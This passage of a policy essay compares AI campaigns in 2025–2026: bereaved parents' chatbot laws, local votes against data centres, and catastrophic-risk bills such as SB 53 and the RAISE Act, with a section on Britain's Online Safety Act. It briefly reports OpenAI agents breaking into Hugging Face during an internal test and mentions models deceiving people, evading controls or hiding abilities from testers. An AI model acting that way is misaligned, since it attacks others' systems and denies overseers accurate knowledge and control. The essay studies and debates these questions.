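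Figures for projects "blocked" need similar care. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects "blocked or delayed" by March 2025. Of that, $18 billion was blocked and $46 billion was delayed, and some of the delayed data centres may still open. A blocked developer can also build in another county, and the announced prices may include plans that would never have been funded. The totals show that opponents can cause developers a lot of trouble, but they don't measure how much construction opponents prevented.

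In many towns, the data centre had not yet been built, so residents who voted against it were trying to prevent higher bills or dry wells that they had not yet experienced. They could look at towns that already had data centres, just as Californians looked at New Orleans before paying for levees. They therefore succeeded partly because of past harm, which had usually happened to other people.

Candidates also campaigned on data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers", though Democrats did well across the country that night. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice. This result does not conflict with polls that put AI well behind the cost of living, because people can name several major factors and the question combined data centres with every other worry about AI.

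Results from higher levels of government were more modest. Newsom signed seven bills on data centres' energy and water use in September. On 9 November, the US Senate voted 73–25 to take up a bill on data centres' electricity costs. The bill would protect households from some of those costs, but it would also change federal permitting, which people in Ohio may not have wanted.

### Laws against a catastrophe that has not happened

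In February 2024, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them if a model caused a disaster. The legislature passed it comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September after heavy lobbying by technology companies.

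Newsom did not cite a lack of victims as a reason for his veto, and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He objected that the bill covered models because of their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. These may not have been his real reasons, and he also wanted to keep AI companies in California. But he evidently saw no need to defend waiting for a disaster.

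Newsom then asked a group of experts for an alternative. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency. The experts had no AI catastrophe to cite, so they argued from the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies had known more about the dangers than they told the public.

Wiener used their recommendations in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Any number of chatbot-linked deaths in separate incidents would not meet that definition.

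New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. It would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to remove that ban and cut the maximum fines from $30 million to $3 million. The law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's legislature also passed a bill on catastrophic risk, SB 315.

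The sponsors of the California and New York bills talked openly about mass harm, but they put much of their effort into making the rules sound ordinary. Wiener said that SB 1047 asked companies to run the tests they had already promised. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state Senate, compared AI without safeguards to a car without seatbelts or airbags. The argument that companies should keep their promises is useful to a campaign without past victims, because a legislator can accept it without deciding how likely extinction is.

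The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. It would require incident reports and independent audits, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two other AI safety bills. But in October the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee endorsed a "kill switch" for AI, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

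A federal law could also weaken what the states have done. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October that would have overridden SB 53, and that after AI safety campaigners objected, the company said it would revise that part. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a reworked FRONTIER Act that would override only weaker state laws. Democrats had by then won majorities in both chambers, but the new Congress would not meet until January, and Trump could veto its bills.

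### The results side by side

| | Chatbot deaths | Data centres | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 12 months from Garcia's lawsuit to SB 243 | Months, for a local measure | 19 months from SB 1047's introduction to SB 53; nine for the RAISE Act |
| Notable votes | 22–0 in a Senate committee | 40 of 41 local contests | 58–1 and 119–22 in New York |
| Main duties | Age checks, time limits, crisis protocols, audits | Caps on size or power, pauses, some bans | Published safety plans, incident reports |
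| Enforcement | Attorneys general, some private lawsuits | Local planning powers | Attorneys general |
| Federal result in autumn 2026 | Committee approval, no law | One bill advancing in the Senate | Several bills, no law |

How the campaigns compare on speed depends on the starting date used for each. The parents' campaign looks slower if counted from Sewell's death than from his mother's lawsuit. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction came out in May 2023, more than two years before SB 53, and a few people had been warning about the risk for decades.

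California allows a closer comparison, because Newsom dealt with both the parents and the campaigners against catastrophic risk. He vetoed a strong bill from each group and signed a weaker one. The two weaker bills, SB 243 on chatbots and SB 53 on catastrophic risk, were signed within about two weeks of each other. In that first round, having identified victims made little visible difference.

The parents did better in the second round. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors. The next day he signed Adam's Law, which directly restricts what companies can offer children. Adam's story may well have been decisive, since the law carries his name and his mother spoke at the signing. But OpenAI and the campaign group Common Sense Media had agreed in January to support a joint ballot measure on children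 and AI, which gave legislators and companies a reason to settle on a law before voters could pass one.

### Other reasons the campaigns fared differently

Garcia could draw on an existing movement. Kang describes a video call on which Garcia told her story to parents who had lost children to harms they blamed on social media. Julianna Arnold, whose daughter died in 2022, later founded the group Parents Rise with nine other families and worked with the chatbot families. The social media parents knew which offices to visit and how to get into a hearing, which made them similar to the earthquake lobby that Birkland studied.

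The victims in the parents' campaign were also children. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025 after a relationship with Gemini, and his family sued Google. The company said that AI models "are not perfect" and that the chatbot had referred him to a crisis hotline. Gavalas is as much an identified victim as Adam Raine, but Adam's Law and New York's law are written for users under 18. Legislators have reasons to treat adults differently, including adults' freedom to use legal products. Still, if identified victims were the main reason for these laws, we might expect more laws to protect people like Gavalas.

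Protecting children also appeals to both parties. Opposition to data centres does too, since most Republicans oppose them in their own communities. Fear of extinction has grown mainly among liberals, but the RAISE Act still passed the New York Senate almost unanimously, and the FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties. Party politics has so far been more of an obstacle in Washington than in state legislatures.

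As with blinding lasers, companies resisted rules less when the rules demanded little of them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and OpenAI supported Adam's Law because each company could comply and keep selling its main products. Companies fought SB 1047 and AB 1064 much harder. Two campaigns that won the same number of laws may therefore have changed corporate behaviour by very different amounts.

Data centre opponents had another advantage, because they could often bypass legislatures. Citizens started more than half of the November measures. Data Center Resistance, a group on the opponents' side, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to one, but the companies still lost. They may find it easier to persuade a few dozen legislators than thousands of voters who will live near the site. Campaigners on catastrophic risk have no equivalent vote, because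 a town that refuses a data centre can't stop a company from training a dangerous model somewhere else.

The campaigns also helped one another. In July 2025, the Senate removed from Trump's budget bill a measure that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws, as Lima-Strong (2025) discusses in *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy Amid Federal Debate*. Parents returned to Washington that December to protest against another attempt to override state laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which address risks with no past victims, depended on the same state powers, so the parents of chatbot victims may deserve some credit for the survival of both laws.

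### Can three cases measure the effect of victims?

New York and California passed laws on catastrophic risk even though it had no past victims, while parents campaigning over social media harms could point to identified victims and still got no federal law. These results don't show whether policy attention rises mainly after harm or a visible accident, because the three campaigns differ in their allies, opponents and demands as well as their victims.

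The state chatbot bills would make a better test. Researchers could take all 98 bills that the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking, note which states had a bereaved family campaigning locally, and compare how often and how quickly bills passed in those states and in others. They would need to allow for differences such as which party controlled the state, and for families whose stories reached the whole country. They would also need to measure what each law required. If they counted only laws passed, Colorado would look like a success for bereaved parents, even though Montoya called the bill's exemptions "get-out-of-jail-free cards" for the industry.

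## Should campaigns on catastrophe lead with present harms?

In 2026, bereaved parents won stricter rules in California than campaigners on catastrophic risk did. Some people who fear a catastrophe therefore want campaigns to begin with harms the public already recognises. Trippenbach and colleagues argue for this in four steps.

1. Present AI harms move more people to act than warnings of extinction do.
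2. Pressure over those harms raises the salience of AI.
3. Once AI is salient, politicians have a reason to pass rules that companies oppose.
4. Some of those rules also reduce catastrophic risk.

They call the pressure on politicians "policy demand". They also compare AI to the environment, where people once saw air quality, wildlife and energy security as separate issues and gradually came to treat them as one cause. They offer the comparison as an illustration and do not predict that AI will follow the same path.

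Message tests support the first step. The main evidence for the second is that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when Adam Raine's death was reported. But a year later, AI still ranked well behind living costs as a public concern. The third step fits the local votes on data centres better than it fits Congress, which has still passed no chatbot law.

Trippenbach and colleagues also claim that politicians will not defy the companies without public pressure over everyday harms. That seems too strong. California had already enacted SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk, when their paper appeared in November 2025, and the bill's supporters had argued for it mainly on grounds other than everyday harms. Trippenbach and colleagues could reply that SB 53 is weak, and that a stronger law would need a public that cared more.

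### Which rules would help with both?

The last step is the hardest to defend, because a law can protect chatbot users without making an advanced system any easier to control. Australia's House of Representatives passed a bill in October 2026 that would ban chatbots from seeking "emotional intimacy" with users, according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* (2026). Even if the ban worked perfectly, a company could lose control of a system that writes software and never chats with anyone.

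Other rules could serve both purposes, but only if legislators write them broadly enough.

| Rule | Help for chatbot users | Help against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks and time limits | Reduce children's exposure | Almost none |
| Independent audits | Find products that encourage self-harm | Only if auditors also test whether a system deceives people or evades controls |
| Incident reporting | Shows how often people come to harm | Only if companies must also report near misses in their own tests |
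| Liability | Gives companies a financial reason to prevent deaths | Some, for disasters that leave a company to sue and people to sue it |
| Testing before release | Finds faults before the public does | Some, but misses dangers that arise during training or internal use |

Consumer law usually applies when a company sells a product, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. If a law had required safety checks only before release, the checks would have come too late to prevent that attack.

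An article in TIME makes a good case for audits, which have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also catch systems that undermine human control. But these two kinds of audit require different skills. Someone who can tell whether a chatbot responds safely to a depressed teenager may not know how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities from its testers.

Some critics of extinction warnings also accept a version of the fourth step. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that work on present problems can also counter longer-term existential risks. One of its examples is AI in a nuclear weapons system, where a flawed and fairly stupid program could be more dangerous than a brilliant one. Rules that made ordinary systems more reliable would reduce that danger, but they would help less with a very capable system pursuing the wrong goal.

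Trippenbach and colleagues admit that a campaign could stall at age limits or symbolic bans, or provoke companies into organising against it. They therefore want campaigners to keep linking each harm to broader rules. How often that works matters more than how many laws pass. If a campaign on chatbots wins ten laws, one of which also helps against loss of control, and a campaign on catastrophe wins two laws that both help, the second campaign has done twice as much about catastrophe.

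### Molly Russell and the Online Safety Act

Britain has the best example of a law that came to cover much more than the harm behind one child's death. Molly Russell was 14 when she died by suicide in 2017, after seeing a great deal of material about depression and self-harm on social media. Her father, Ian, began speaking publicly about her death in 2019. At the inquest in September 2022, the coroner found that the material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way", as The Independent reported.

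The coroner then sent a report to the government and to Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter, as listed in Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Molly Russell* (2022). He recommended that ministers consider an independent regulator and new laws to protect children online, according to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022).

Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023. Molly's death had given the campaign much of its force, but the government had promised legislation in 2018, before most people had heard of her. The bill already existed by the time the inquest ended, and the mental health charity Mind responded by calling for urgent progress on it. The Act also covers terrorism, people smuggling and animal cruelty, as Marie Claire UK's *Is the Online Safety Act enough to keep children safe?* explains.

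The Act began to cover AI after another scandal. In early 2026, Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, produced sexualised images of women and children at users' request. The regulator, Ofcom, could investigate X, but a chatbot running separately from any social network might have been entirely outside its powers, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026). In February, the government promised to make chatbot providers protect users from illegal content (Ziady, *AI chatbots to face strict online safety rules in UK*, 2026).

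This supports Trippenbach and colleagues up to a point. Ministers could respond quickly because they had a law to amend and a regulator to enforce it. One technology researcher told Yan (2026) that the Act is like a house to which Parliament can add furniture later (*UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*).

However, the Act expanded to cover chatbots because they had already harmed identifiable people, and the promised duty concerned illegal content, so it would not restrain a system that escaped from a laboratory. By contrast, the government set up the AI Security Institute, Britain's main body for testing advanced models, in 2023 because ministers were worried about the most advanced AI, after scientists and company leaders had publicly warned of extinction.

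The Act's growth has critics on both sides. Ministers asked for powers to rewrite parts of it, with Parliament able only to accept or reject each change. Lorna Woods, a law professor quoted by Yan, said the new rules could amount to about a third of the existing regime. Critics fear that companies will lobby ministers privately and that a future government will use the same powers for its own purposes. An Amnesty International specialist called the Act "a bit like Frankenstein" because governments had added so many parts to it.

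Other campaigners thought the extension to chatbots was too narrow. Walsh, in *Tech companies must be criminally liable for harmful chatbots*, wanted companies to prove chatbots were safe before selling them and to face criminal liability if they did not. Her organisation, the Online Safety Act Network, had the support of 43 others. A duty to prove safety in advance would be more useful against catastrophic risk than a duty to remove illegal images, especially if it also covered models that companies use internally. So campaigners on catastrophe may gain more from joining the argument about how to protect children than from simply helping any child safety bill to pass.

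### The case for saying it plainly

Nate Soares rejects the indirect approach. In MIRI's 2025 *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that people who fear extinction should say so "loudly and often". He thinks listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief and dismiss the belief for that reason.

Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest warning was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and thought the process could begin within three years. The guests had softened their message and so gave him a weaker argument than the one he already believed.

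Soares's other main example is SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. After the veto, one drafter concluded that the bill should have been milder still, while Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary business regulation, and that asking for safety reports to prevent everyone's death looked "fishy". He acknowledges that the veto fits both explanations.

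Newsom later signed the milder SB 53, which supports the drafter's view of what could pass. But Soares would probably object that publishing a safety plan does not stop a company from building something it can't control. A campaign that leads with chatbots could win even less, since a legislator who has been told only about harm to children has no reason to regulate anything else. Passing a law may also make officials feel they have dealt with AI, which Kingdon thought was one way policy windows close.

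Soares's evidence that plain speaking works comes mostly from early readers of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. But famous people they emailed without an introduction seldom replied, and most elected officials declined to comment. No member of Congress who praised the book privately would endorse it publicly. This suggests that some influential people will listen to a blunt warning, but that politicians find it much easier to offer private praise than to cast a vote.

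The argument from honesty applies whether or not bluntness works. A campaigner who lobbies for chatbot rules mainly because she fears extinction, and hides this, is misleading the people she recruits, who might have chosen differently if they had known her reason. But if she cares about both problems, she can start with the one her audience already knows without misleading anyone. A fair test is whether she would be comfortable with her audience reading what she tells her colleagues.

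People can speak plainly about a catastrophe without being certain it will happen. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% can say so, and it would be dishonest for them to sound as confident as someone who thinks it is 95%. Soares adds that he is defending bold content, and that an arrogant tone can still put people off.

Campaigners can also lead with different concerns for different audiences. Being direct about extinction worked for ControlAI with parliamentarians who had time for a meeting, but extinction came last in tests of short messages on the public. Starting a leaflet with jobs and a briefing with extinction is reasonable as long as neither hides the other concern.

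### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Many people who work on present AI harms think extinction campaigns already get too much attention. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing problems. The journal article *AI and the falling sky* makes the same objection and points to the conflict of interest when technology leaders dominate public debate about ethics.

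Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, give a more detailed version. They argue that catastrophe talk makes AI products sound powerful, pushes aside disputes about energy, labour and data, and encourages licensing rules that only large companies can afford. They also complain that talk of "rogue" agents after the Hugging Face attack made a corporate security failure sound like unpredictable behaviour by a machine. Campaigners on catastrophe can use this last complaint too, because blaming the agents lets the company escape responsibility.

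Whether licensing protects large developers from smaller rivals depends on the rule. SB 53 gives them little protection because its main duties fall on large developers. Companies also fought SB 1047 hard, which suggests that warnings of catastrophe don't reliably serve their interests.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the objection into separate claims about investment, executives' influence, companies' public statements and legislation. They attribute the nearly eightfold growth in generative AI investment between 2022 and 2023 more to ChatGPT than to talk of extinction. They also note that Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in the same period as he vetoed SB 1047. They conclude that the objection is largely unsupported, but accept that some trade-offs may exist. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns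 on extinction risk.

The disagreement is partly about what "distraction" means, because a warning could affect individuals and institutions differently.

| Possible distraction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People care less about present harms | Hoes and Gilardi's randomised experiments found no such effect |
| Funders give less to groups working on present harms | Such groups kept receiving grants, but nobody knows what they would have received otherwise |
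| Experts move away from present harms | No direct test |
| Legislators spend less time on present harms | Governments have acted on both, but no study isolates the effect of extinction warnings |

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals that does not settle questions about funding, expertise or regulators' attention. There is some reason for concern about institutions. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) finds a "visibility gap" between the documented harms that researchers study and the largely hypothetical ones that influential international initiatives discuss. This gap does not show that the initiatives would have discussed the documented harms if they had set the hypothetical ones aside, since an international summit may focus on global dangers and leave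 local ones to national governments.

Researchers could test whether extinction warnings crowd out work on present harms by counting committee hearings, grants and new research posts on those harms in places where the warnings became prominent at different times. A similar count could show whether campaigns on chatbots crowd out work on catastrophe.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the *Nature* editorial by arguing that regulators will have to deal with both kinds of risk and should do so together. This is easiest when both groups want the same rule. The argument offers little help when one group wants cleaner training data, the other wants tests for deception, and there is money for only one.

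### Using a family's story

Campaigners who lead with present harms will often want to tell the story of somebody's death. Families may welcome this, since many bereaved parents campaign so that others won't suffer the same loss. But they may not want their child's death to be used to introduce an argument about superintelligence.

Consent therefore has to cover the purpose as well as the story. A mother who agrees to describe her son's death in support of age limits has not agreed to support a halt to AI development. Campaigners should tell her what they ultimately want, and let her withdraw if their aims change. They can legally repeat many details from news reports and court papers without asking her, but she might not have wanted them to. Her son cannot consent, which is a reason to leave out intimate details that aren't necessary to the argument.

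To be accurate, a campaign that cites a death has to preserve any uncertainty about its cause. The coroner said that online content had contributed to Molly Russell's death alongside depression, so a poster saying that an app killed her would go further than he did. The cause is also disputed in the chatbot cases. Campaigners also need to avoid implying that such deaths are common, because nobody has established how common they are. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that vivid cases can make people overestimate how often they occur, but still recommend using them to make AI a more salient issue. That recommendation is hard to defend unless the campaign corrects any false impression of frequency it creates.

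A suicide linked to a chatbot may be fair evidence that a company released a product without understanding how it would respond to a vulnerable person. A campaigner can use that to argue for outside testing, but has to make the case about catastrophe separately, because the suicide is not evidence that AI will try to take over the world.

The family should also benefit from the law the campaign wants. Ian Russell has said that the Online Safety Act is not "job done", and bereaved parents have pressed for access to their children's data. The Act gave them some help with this, and in 2026 the government promised to preserve data after a child's death, according to PC Gamer's *'No platform gets a free pass'* (2026). A campaign that uses such families' stories should be willing to fight for these measures, even though they do nothing about catastrophic risk.

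By this standard, using Adam Raine's story to promote SB 53 alone would have been wrong, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes deaths like his. Campaigners could use it to promote a bill that required auditors to test both whether AI models encourage self-harm and whether they try to escape human control. If companies then offered to accept the escape test in exchange for dropping the self-harm test, the campaigners would owe it to the family to refuse, or at least to give them a say in the decision.
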